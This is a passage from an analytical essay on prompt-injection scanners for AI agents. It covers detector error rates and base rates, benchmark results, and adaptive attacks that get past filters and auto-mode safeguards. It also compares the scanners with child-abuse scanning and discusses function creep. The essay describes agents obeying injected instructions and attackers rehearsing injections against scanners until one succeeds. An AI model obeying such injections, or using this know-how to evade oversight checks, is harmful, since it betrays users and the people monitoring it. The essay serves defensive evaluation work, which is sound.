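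PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it hadn't, so training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Liu found no attacks shared between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the benchmarks, but that data did consist of documents and tool outputs with planted instructions.

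False alarms are easier to predict than detection. Detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo tended to raise many on τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation for detection was 0.28. A provider can therefore learn a good deal about a detector's false alarms by testing it on ordinary tool outputs, without writing any attacks.

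Testing has to include tool outputs, though. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so its false-positive rate would look acceptable if it were tested only on those.

Much of the false flagging comes from formatting. AgentDojo returns records with a label before each value, and removing the labels cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on one set from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a note on where a text came from. When Liu marked the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate dropped from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes are easy to make, but they didn't fix a bad detector. Even with the labels removed, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

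Real tool outputs are messier than these simulated records, so a provider's own figures could be quite different. Liu also couldn't test the closed commercial scanners. The detection rates are upper limits because the attacks were fixed, and an adaptive attacker would evade detection more often, but the false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker.

### Fifty texts in one task

A 1% false-alarm rate can affect a large share of tasks, because an agent may read many texts in a single task. If a scanner flags a share *f* of harmless texts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless texts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For 50 texts, that chance is 39.5% at a 1% rate and 4.9% at a 0.1% rate. Fifty is an illustrative number, and a long coding job could involve several times as many.

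In practice, false alarms aren't independent. In Liu's results, Prompt Guard 1, Meta's earlier detector, flagged slightly more of the AgentDojo outputs than ProtectAI v2 did (31.9% against 30.1%), but it would have stopped far fewer tasks (53.6% against 69.1%) because its false alarms were concentrated in fewer of them.

When false flags cluster, they fall mainly on a few users. If a bank's standard confirmation message sets off the scanner, it will do so every time, and an agent that uses that bank may never finish a payment. The average rate across all customers would hardly show the problem. A repeated mistake is easy to find and fix, though, if the affected customers can report it.

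### When real attacks are rare

The arithmetic gets worse when almost everything an agent reads is harmless. Let *p* be the share of texts that contain an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are real is then:

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose, for illustration, that one text in 100,000 contains an injection, and that the scanner catches 80% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. Among ten million texts, it would flag 80 of the 100 injections and 99,999 harmless texts, so fewer than one flag in a thousand marks an actual injection. The table keeps the injection rate and the catch rate fixed and varies the false-positive rate.

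| False-positive rate | False alarms in ten million texts | Share of flags that are real | Chance of a false alarm in 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 0.08% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 44% | 0.05% |

Even with one false alarm per 100,000 harmless texts, more than half the flags can be wrong. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the public web, reports an example in *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). It ran a conservative search through 584,107 llms.txt files, which are guides to websites that their owners write for AI models. The search flagged ten files as classic injections. Staff read all ten and found that six were false alarms, so 60% of the flags were wrong even though the false-positive rate was only about 0.001%.

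The four genuine injections were fairly harmless. One asked the AI to become a catgirl, and another told it to bark like a dog and fetch a second file.

### How rare are injections?

The assumed rate of one in 100,000 is close to the rates found on the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The rate in Common Crawl's four files works out to one in 146,000.

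Along with every page, a web server sends headers, lines of technical information that browsers don't display but that an agent's tools may pass on to the model. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Signals Corps, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, scanned the headers from 217 million page responses and found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems. Nearly all of these pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file. Only 30 sites sent injections, 22 of them as pranks. A detector that judged headers by their names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 sites. The company later scanned llms.txt files and found injection attempts at two of 113,457 sites.

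A firm in this business has a commercial interest in finding danger, which makes such low numbers more believable.

Many of the injections weren't aimed at users. Khodayari and colleagues also drew on two other search services, which brought their collection to 15,387 injections. The largest group was meant to make the AI produce rubbish. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work, about 3,100 to expose automated visitors, and only 13 to extract confidential data.

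Still, none of these scans measures how often an agent meets an attack, because they leave out email, private files and shared documents, where an attacker can target a particular person. Google chose the public web for a similar search because it is easy to observe, but acknowledged that attackers have many other channels. Someone whose inbox an attacker has targeted faces a much higher rate than one in 100,000.

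The searches also rely mostly on known phrases, so they miss injections in new wording. And a server can send one page to a web crawler and another to an agent. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, which is the first step towards sending agents a different page.

Some dangerous text contains no injection. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study of 8,265 llms.txt files at defence contractors and other large companies. The researchers found that 120 of the files were ordinary documentation that mistakenly pointed to a software package or web domain nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and put up packages that would contact their server when run, and the first response arrived within an hour.

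The rate is also rising. Google's count of malicious injections grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. At that pace, though, a tenfold increase would take more than two years.

### Error rates in message scanning

Companies have been scanning private messages for child abuse for longer, and those that do it in the EU have to report their errors. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the figures for 2023 and 2024. The ratios in the table are shares of flags or sanctions that turned out to be wrong, so they can't be compared with Liu's false-positive rates, which give the share of all harmless texts that were flagged.

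| Company | What the error ratio measures | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Matches with known images that reviewers didn't confirm | 1.14% | 0.54% |
| Meta | Items that Meta acted on and later restored | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Yubo | Flags for new images or grooming on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |

LinkedIn found only three illegal images in the two years and reported no errors. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a ratio.

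Matching against a list of known images rarely flags harmless material in ordinary use. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. Even if all of those identifications had been wrong, Microsoft would have made fewer than three mistakes per million items. A 1% false-positive rate would have produced 96 million false alarms at the same volume.

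An injection scanner can't work from such a list, so Yubo's classifiers are the closer comparison. The ratio of 13% to 20% is bad if a flag leads to an accusation, but it is far better than in the illustration above, where 99.9% of flags were wrong. This may be partly because grooming is more common on a social app for young people than injections are on the web. Yubo didn't report how many conversations it scanned, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

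Meta's figure probably understates its mistakes, because it includes only those that Meta reversed after a user appealed. In 2023 users appealed against action on about 254,500 items, and Meta restored about 11,600. If a user abandoned the account instead of appealing, the figure counts Meta's action as correct.

German police statistics seem to show a very different error rate. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports in 2024 from NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, and found 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), which it published with the interior ministry (BMI) and the government's commissioner on child abuse (UBSKM). Critics of scanning could conclude that it is wrong nearly half the time.

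A correct match can still be useless to the police, because companies report to NCMEC under American law, and a picture that is illegal in the United States may be legal in Germany. Sweden also told the Commission that not all the reports it receives describe crimes under Swedish law, and that several reports may concern the same user.

The distinction matters less to the person reported, whose name a company has sent to the authorities even if the picture was legal, and to the officers who have to read every report. heise online's *Sexual abuse* describes BKA officials as overwhelmed, and says that the agency eventually passed about 16,000 cases to state authorities as a result of the 205,000 reports. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported in June that more than 10,000 reports a month were still arriving even after the EU's temporary rules on voluntary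 scanning had lapsed.

The Commission says that reviewers overwhelmingly confirm the flags and that some tools make only one mistake in 50 billion. It admits that it can't tell from its data whether the scanning is proportionate, but says it found no sign that it isn't. The campaigner Patrick Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, calls it reckless to make the rules permanent on that basis. He has a point about the burden of proof, since companies have had years to produce comparable figures. The Commission reports that none of them used the legally required standard form in 2024 because, they said, it had arrived too late.

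### What a false alarm costs

The same false-positive rate can be trivial or intolerable, depending on what happens after a flag. In the illustration with a 1% rate, the scanner raises about 1,250 false alarms for each injection it catches. Suppose each false alarm only warns the agent, which spends ten seconds checking the text again. Users then lose about three and a half hours per injection caught, spread over many people. If the scanner drops the text instead, and each user needs ten minutes to notice and finish the job by hand, they lose more than 200 hours in total.

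Those hours also have to be weighed against what the injection would have done. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on injections from the web, in 5,200 trials. The models obeyed at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when they received the page with its structure intact. So most of the injections that a scanner catches on the web would have failed anyway. A careful attacker would succeed more often than these mostly crude attempts, and one success could empty a bank account, so a few hours of scattered delay may still be worthwhile, but two hundred hours of failed tasks is harder to justify.

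A false warning can also disrupt the user's task. A program's manual, for example, is supposed to contain instructions. If a user asks an agent to install the program by following the manual, a false warning about it may lead the agent to skip a step or stop to ask.

Human review reduces wrongful penalties but exposes more private text to reviewers. If a provider reviewed injection flags the way these companies review flagged pictures, its staff would read nearly 100,000 harmless texts, many of them private, to confirm 80 attacks. A scanner's false-positive rate therefore affects privacy as well as convenience. If the scanner warns only the agent, nobody has to read the flagged text.

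A mistaken flag does the most damage when it leads to a report to the authorities. In 2022, the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not give the account back. If a reviewer at Google had confirmed the flag, it would count as a success in the company's error ratio.

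An error rate that is acceptable for injection warnings would be indefensible in a scanner that reported users for suspected crimes.

### Who gets flagged most?

People who write about prompt injection are at obvious risk of false alarms, because they quote it. Of the six false alarms in Common Crawl, two came from one engineer's blog about how language models work and a third from a programming library's documentation. Khodayari and colleagues had to discard about half of their matches, and name tutorials, documentation, code examples and news articles as typical cases. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes the same weakness in trained classifiers, which can flag harmless prompts because they contain words such as "ignore" or "system". A security researcher whose agent reads mostly such material would probably get many more false alarms than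 the average user, though nobody seems to have measured the rate for individual users.

Programmers are also likely to have harmless text flagged. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the README files that introduce projects on GitHub, compared with 9.4% of Liu's general text as a whole. This was largely due to formatting such as tables, badges and links, and the rate fell to 5.6% when Liu removed it.

Scanning could also harm website owners who write to AI systems in self-defence. An author who adds a line telling AI models to ignore their instructions and leave the biography alone has written an injection by most definitions, so a scanner that drops the page would be working as designed. A user asking when the author's next reading takes place would then get no answer, and the author would lose an audience member.

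Evidence is missing on how often scanners flag harmless text in less common languages. Liu doesn't break the results down by language, and neither does Common Crawl, although its files were in 106 languages and about a quarter weren't in English. Liu found that detectors work best on text that resembles their training data, so a classifier trained mostly on English might flag harmless Amharic or Welsh too often, or miss attacks in those languages. Providers could measure false flags by running their scanners on ordinary documents in each language, which requires no customer data.

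## Does scanning stop injection?

A scanner that rarely flags harmless text is still useless if it misses the attacks. The number it misses depends mostly on who is attacking. Scanners appear to work best against old attacks from public collections and worst against an attacker who can rewrite an attack each time it fails.

### Old attacks from public collections

Developers usually train a classifier on part of the data from collections of known attacks and test it on the rest. Liu found that a detector's score on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its score on another. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the usual method overstates detectors' performance.

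Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, used about 105,000 malicious and harmless texts from 18 collections to train and test a classifier. The classifier read a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. In the usual kind of test, where the training and test texts come from the same collections, it scored a random malicious text higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. On collections that were missing from its training data, that figure fell to 91.2%.

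The classifier had probably learned to recognise some of the collections. Several contain only attacks and others only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron, so knowing a text's source is often enough to label it correctly. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time.

Fomin also tried ready-made detectors on indirect injections. ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of them and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37%. Deepset's detector caught more than 99.9%, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless text, so it would stop most ordinary work. Fomin's own classifier caught about two thirds of the injections and flagged about 7% of harmless text.

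A general-purpose model acting as judge was even less predictable, catching between 11% and 93% of the injections depending on which of four sets of instructions it was given. With the instructions that led it to catch 93%, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. Customers therefore learn very little about how well a provider's check works if the provider says only that an AI model checks for injections.

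### Injections from real web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more realistic test. The researchers, several of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, started with pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the injections as they found them and rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy. They paired each attacked page with an otherwise identical copy without the injection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the type of page.

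The collection process also provides rare data on a working scanner's false alarms. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added other pages that matched suspicious phrases, removed duplicates and had three language models vote on the rest. Only 58,036 pages passed, so by that fairly strict standard roughly nine in ten of the classifier's flags were wrong.

The researchers tested three formats in which agents receive web pages: the page's HTML code, a simplified version called Markdown, and the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers prepare for screen readers. Each cell below shows the share of injections caught, then the share of clean pages flagged. The first figure is calculated from the accuracy and error rates that the researchers published.

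| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% / 66.9% | 94% / 68.7% | 98% / 71.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% / 30.3% | 62% / 14.8% | 74% / 35.0% |

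BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector model that the researchers trained on part of the collection. It costs about 18 cents per thousand pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the large commercial models. With a stricter threshold that flagged about 1% of clean pages, it still caught 97% of the injections in HTML and about 84% in the other two formats.

A small model trained on captured injections beat far larger ones, which is some evidence for the providers' claim that watching real traffic produces better scanners. But the training and test pages came from the same collection, the arrangement Fomin warns about. The researchers recorded the date of each injection, so they could test the detector on attacks newer than its training data. New combinations of attack type, position and goal appeared in every quarter of 2026.

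Screenshots were harder for some models. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 95% of the injections in HTML but also flagged nearly half the clean pages. With screenshots, it caught about 25% of the injections and flagged 7% of the clean ones. BrowseSafe-Guard has a separate version for images, which caught 93% of the injections and flagged 6% of the clean images. An agent that works through the screen needs a scanner tested on screenshots.

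The collection covers dozens of languages, but Chen and colleagues give no detection rates for individual languages. Most of the injections are in English, even on pages in other languages. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language. The collection has three pages in Amharic and one in Welsh, far too few to tell whether a scanner works in either.

Ready-made detectors did much worse in *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine of them on pages containing injections that had at least partly hijacked a browsing agent. The three with the best balance of hits and false alarms caught 14%, 22% and 32% of the injections, and flagged between 0% and 5.5% of clean pages. When the detectors were given only the attacker's text, without the surrounding page, the best result rose to about 60%. All nine had near-perfect scores in their makers' own evaluations.

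ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% of harmless text in Fomin's test, but here it flagged 98.2% of the clean pages and 89.5% of the attacked ones. A flag from it was therefore weak evidence that a page was safe.

Syros and colleagues made all 817 attacked pages in their test by inserting different injections into 31 original pages, so the test is narrower than the page count suggests. Four of the nine detectors were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta built mainly to catch harmful conversations. The results are a good reason to doubt the published score of a downloaded detector, but they don't show that a provider with its own training data would do as badly.

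### Catching the injections that matter

An agent ignores many injections on its own, so a scanner protects the user only if it catches the ones the agent would obey. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found that some detectors are worse at catching these than their overall scores suggest. They adapted five methods that read a model's internal state, and compared attacks the model obeyed with attacks it ignored.

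On the open model Qwen, a method called PIShield ranked failed attacks above harmless text 90% of the time, but successful attacks only 64% of the time. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's request, did better on successful attacks (95%) than on failed ones (69%). On Google's Gemma model, one method did barely better than chance on successful attacks.

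Detectors like these require access to the model's internals. For a closed model, only the provider has that access, so if these detectors turn out to be the best, that would be a good argument for scanning on the provider's servers.

Chen and colleagues found a different reason to scan separately. They had fifteen models carry out tasks on attacked pages, and in a separate test asked the same models whether the pages contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page when asked only to check for an attack. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. A second reading by the same model could therefore have stopped many of these attacks.

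### Attackers who adapt

The results so far come from attacks that don't adapt to the scanner. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success rates. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Four of the defences were filters. The attacks got past PIGuard 71% of the time and past the other three, including Google's commercial Model Armor, more than 90% of the time.

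The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave the attacker plenty of computing power and more information about the filters than a provider would normally reveal. They tested whether each defence could be beaten and deliberately did not assess how hard that was. They still thought filters were useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

Newer results are less lopsided. In the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Without a defence, 52.4% succeeded, so PIGuard stopped roughly half of the attacks that would have got through, whereas CaMeL stopped all of them.

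Chen and colleagues measured how much a scanner, BrowseSafe-Guard, slows an attacker. They gave the attacker up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, against an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without the scanner. The scanner replaced each page it flagged with a block notice.

| | No scanner | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded at the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
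| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average number of attempts (64 if none succeeded) | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Tasks completed when nobody was attacking | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The scanner blocked 94.5% of the original injections, but it lowered a persistent attacker's final success rate by only about nine percentage points. It also lowered the task completion rate by nearly seven points, even when there was no attack.

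The scanner helped more against attacks meant to change something, such as a file or a message, than against attacks meant only to distort the agent's answer. Success within 64 attempts fell from 82% to 67% for the first kind and from 98% to 91% for the second. This weakens the case for adding a scanner to an agent with limited powers to catch distorted answers, because a persistent attacker usually got past this one.

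Models themselves have become much harder to fool with attacks written for other models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that attacks people wrote for a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But they also found that a more capable automated attacker could still reliably hijack models that had seemed robust, and that every model they tested became easier to hijack as the attacker improved.

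They switched off Google's external filters for this test, so the result applies to the models, not the scanners. The attacker's goal in each scenario was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, and a model might refuse a plainly dangerous one more often. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that better models will make scanning unnecessary, since attackers can use better models too.

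### Two tests of auto mode

In an evaluation that Anthropic published in August 2026, none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded, which appears to be the best result for any system that includes a scanner. The company Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were new to the models tested.

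Even without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded against the newer models only 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160. Auto mode could at best reduce two successes to zero, which is far too small a change to show that the probe or the action classifier contributed anything.

The ten repeats of a scenario may also tend to end the same way. If they always did, the evaluation would amount to 72 separate trials per model, and a true success rate of 4% would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

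The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about safeguards in general, because that model was easier to attack. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time in Auto-review mode, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode. An extra check can therefore block most of the attacks in a fixed set that would otherwise succeed. Anthropic commissioned this test of a competitor's product, and notes that OpenAI has since updated the mode.

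Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with Claude Opus 5 in three of five runs of one attack. He also tried two versions of a second attack, which succeeded in three of five runs and four of five runs. Rehberger said these were small samples and not a general success rate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

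Five runs are still enough to show that an attack exists. An attacker needs only one that works, and the 720 failures can't rule that out because they all came from one set of attacks tuned for another model.

Rehberger's result is weaker evidence about scanning than it first appeared. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) first presented it as a prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic one, because the agent never followed malicious instructions from the website. So an injection scanner might have had nothing to find. The attack does show that auto mode as a whole can let harmful code run, and in a few runs the action classifier stopped the agent from shutting that code down.

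Anthropic's evaluation compares auto mode as a whole with an unguarded agent, so it doesn't isolate the probe's effect. A test of the probe itself would run the same agent with and without it, against an attacker who can adapt to it, as Chen and colleagues did with their own detector. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Rehberger and Willison would rather run the agent in a sandbox with limited network access.

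### Two filters in a row

Providers often answer doubts about one filter by adding another. Suppose that each of two filters misses 20% of injections. An injection gets through only if both miss it:

share that gets through = 20% × (share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses)

If two filters each miss 20% of injections and their errors are independent, 4% of injections get past both. That share could be as low as zero if the filters never miss the same injection, or as high as 20% if they miss exactly the same ones. Filters trained on similar examples are likely to share many of their mistakes.

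For example, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS check every page in the three text formats, which is like running three filters. It missed about 26% of the injections in HTML, 38% in Markdown and 26% in the accessibility tree. If the errors had been independent, all three checks would have missed the same injection about 2.6% of the time (0.26 × 0.38 × 0.26). The actual rate was 12.3%, nearly five times as high but still less than half the miss rate of the best single check.

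False alarms also accumulate. If a flag in any format counts, the combined system flags at least 35% of clean pages, because the accessibility tree check alone flags that many.

The agent resists some injections on its own, but it can fail on the same ones the scanner misses. In the test with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 41 of the 1,024 original injections worked without a scanner. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the original pages, so if its errors were independent of the agent's, about two of the 41 would still have worked. With the scanner, 14 attacks succeeded. These numbers are small, and some of the 14 may have been attempts to disrupt the user's task, which can succeed because the scanner blocks the page.

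Two filters of different kinds should miss fewer of the same attacks. In Claude Code, the probe reads text and the action classifier checks commands without seeing that text, so a phrase that gets past one won't necessarily get past the other. This makes the design better than two text classifiers in a row. But the 4% applies to injections that arrive at random, and an adaptive attacker looks for ones that both filters miss. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem. A company planning for a determined attacker should assume a rate closer to 20% than to 4%, and even the 20% holds only for attacks like those in the test.

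### When a higher cost deters attackers

A scanner that a persistent attacker can beat may still make many attacks unprofitable. Suppose an attacker plants an injection on a web page that 10,000 agents will read, and never learns which of them obeyed. The attacker has one attempt per agent, so the first row of the table above matters most. At a success rate of 4.0% the attack has 400 victims, and at 1.4% it has about 140. If each victim is worth $2 and the attack costs $500 to prepare (both invented figures), the lower success rate turns a $300 profit into a loss of about $220.

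Many real injections are untargeted like this. Everyone whose agent reads a page containing one gets some benefit from the scanner, and if enough providers run one, fewer people will bother to plant injections. Spam filters work similarly, since a spammer has to reach very many people to make money.

Scanning is less of a deterrent when the attacker wants one particular victim. BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17. If software rewrites the attack, seven more attempts cost very little compared with the value of a company's bank balance or unreleased designs.

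Untargeted attackers can also avoid most of the extra work if they can rehearse. Someone with an account for the same product can test attacks on their own agent until one works, then publish only that version. They do the extra work once, however many victims follow, and if all the provider's customers have the same scanner, the finished attack may work on many of them.

Almost all the attacks that Trajectory Labs tuned against Claude Opus 4.7 failed against the next models, even with the safeguards off. If updating a scanner also makes old attacks fail, a provider that retrains its scanner often could force attackers to test and tune their attacks again after each update.

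Attackers who test injections against a scanner on the provider's servers risk being detected, which isn't a risk with a downloaded scanner. The provider receives every failed attempt and can easily spot an account that produces dozens of slightly different injections in an afternoon. To do this, though, it has to keep some record of what its scanner flagged and whose agent was reading it.

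## Does the scanner keep to its purpose?

A record of whose agents repeatedly set off the injection scanner would help a provider catch attackers who are testing their methods. With a different classifier, the same kind of record could help an employer find staff who write to journalists, or a government find people who organise protests. Using a system for purposes beyond the one that justified building it is called function creep. Critics of scanning expect it here because other filters have been put to new uses, though those cases differ a good deal in who made the decision and how openly.

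### Why adding a purpose is easy

Most of the work is in building the first scanner, because the provider has to route every email, file and web page through a classifier, keep the delay short and decide what to do when something is flagged. Scanning for a second category of content can reuse all of that, and the provider may not have to train a new classifier. The teen safety policies in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) are written instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that classifies content according to a policy in its prompt. A developer can make it search for something new by writing a new policy.

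Users would have trouble noticing if a provider started using its scanner for other purposes. They can't see what a classifier looks for, and a scanner that only records what it flags changes nothing on their screens. Each new purpose also tends to be one that few people want to oppose in public, such as preventing child abuse or a school shooting.

False alarms provide some resistance to adding new purposes. Suppose each category of scanning wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts, and the errors are independent. With one category, 4.9% of tasks that involve fifty harmless texts would have at least one false alarm. With ten categories, 39.4% would. If a flag blocks the text, users will complain, which gives the company a reason to keep the number of categories small. If a flag only goes into a log, nobody complains, so scanners that only log flags are probably the most likely to be given new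 purposes.

### Cleanfeed and Newzbin

In June 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, switched on Cleanfeed, a filter that blocked web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's confidential list of child abuse material. BT's routers first picked out traffic to servers that hosted anything on the list. They sent only that traffic to a second machine, which checked the exact page against the list. Customers who requested a listed page saw the message "Web site not found", so they couldn't tell a blocked page from a missing one.

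No law required this filtering. In 2006 a Home Office minister told all internet providers to install similar filters by the end of 2007 or face legislation. By 2009 such filters covered 98.6% of British connections, and the government never introduced the law.

In 2011 Hollywood studios asked the High Court to order BT to block Newzbin, a site that indexed pirated films, with Cleanfeed. The judge agreed that July, in *Twentieth Century Fox v British Telecommunications*, and in October he gave BT two weeks to start. The copyright provision he applied dated from 2003, before Cleanfeed went live. He found the order proportionate partly because BT already had the technology and used it for another purpose. The filter's existence therefore helped to justify its new use, much as critics of scanning would predict.

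A filter built to block child abuse images was now enforcing copyright, which was function creep. But the judge heard BT's objections, named the site and published his reasons. The new use arguably had a firmer legal basis than the original one, which BT had adopted by choice and other companies under threat from a minister. Later steps had less specific legal support. In 2014 the same judge allowed blocking orders against sites that sold counterfeit goods, relying on the court's general powers because no statute specifically provided for such orders.

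The Internet Watch Foundation kept its list limited to child abuse material and never added Newzbin. BT had to block the site separately, so the blocking system gained a second purpose even though the charity had kept to its own. Similarly, an AI provider could keep a promise never to widen its injection classifier, and a court could still order it to run another classifier at the same point.

### New images and grooming in the EU

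In Europe, elected politicians are deciding through legislation whether voluntary scanning should go beyond known images, so the dispute isn't creep in the sense of an operator quietly extending a list. The European Commission's 2022 proposal covered new images and grooming from the start, Yubo was already flagging both in 2023, and Parliament is trying to narrow the search.

The legislative process is not entirely open, because much of what the public knows about the governments' positions comes from leaked minutes. According to the minutes that Meister published in June, Germany favoured extensive scanning, contrary to its government's public statements. Italy, Poland and Austria remained critical of any scanning by providers. The Council's legal service objected that the compromise then under discussion still involved a general search of private communications, but it had no such objection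 to voluntary scanning of public content.

The companies' behaviour this spring is more troubling. By Meister's account, their scanning of private messages was illegal from April at the latest, when the temporary exception lapsed, but they continued. Legislators restored the permission in July. The purpose of the scanning didn't widen in those months, but the episode suggests that an expiry date is a weak safeguard when a company believes in the purpose of its scanner.

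### Tumbler Ridge

AI companies also face the opposite complaint, that they scan and then do too little with what they find. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

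OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It said it had found no credible or imminent planning (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), and it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting. The ban hadn't worked either. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the shooter had a second account, which it discovered only after the police released her name (CP24, 2026). It also set out new steps in the letter and said it would have told the police about the account if those steps had been in place.

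In September British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). According to the security practitioner Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leadership declined. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has not yet answered them on their merits and says British Columbia is the proper place to do so.

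The province relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case which held that a psychotherapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. It wants courts to impose a similar duty on an AI company that has identified a dangerous user. It also argues that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, and is therefore liable for doing so carelessly. If courts accept these arguments, a company that scans for something will be responsible for what it finds, which gives it a strong reason to report more. It could also protect itself by scanning for less. For example, a provider that scanned only for prompt injection could truthfully say that its scanner gave no warning of a shooting.

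Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025. Eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, and nobody has published how many other accounts looked equally alarming but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI said it was concerned about "over-enforcement", such as police turning up unannounced at a young person's door. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns that compulsory reporting would make companies surveil and disclose private conversations on a scale that may conflict with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, says that Canada could legislate but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

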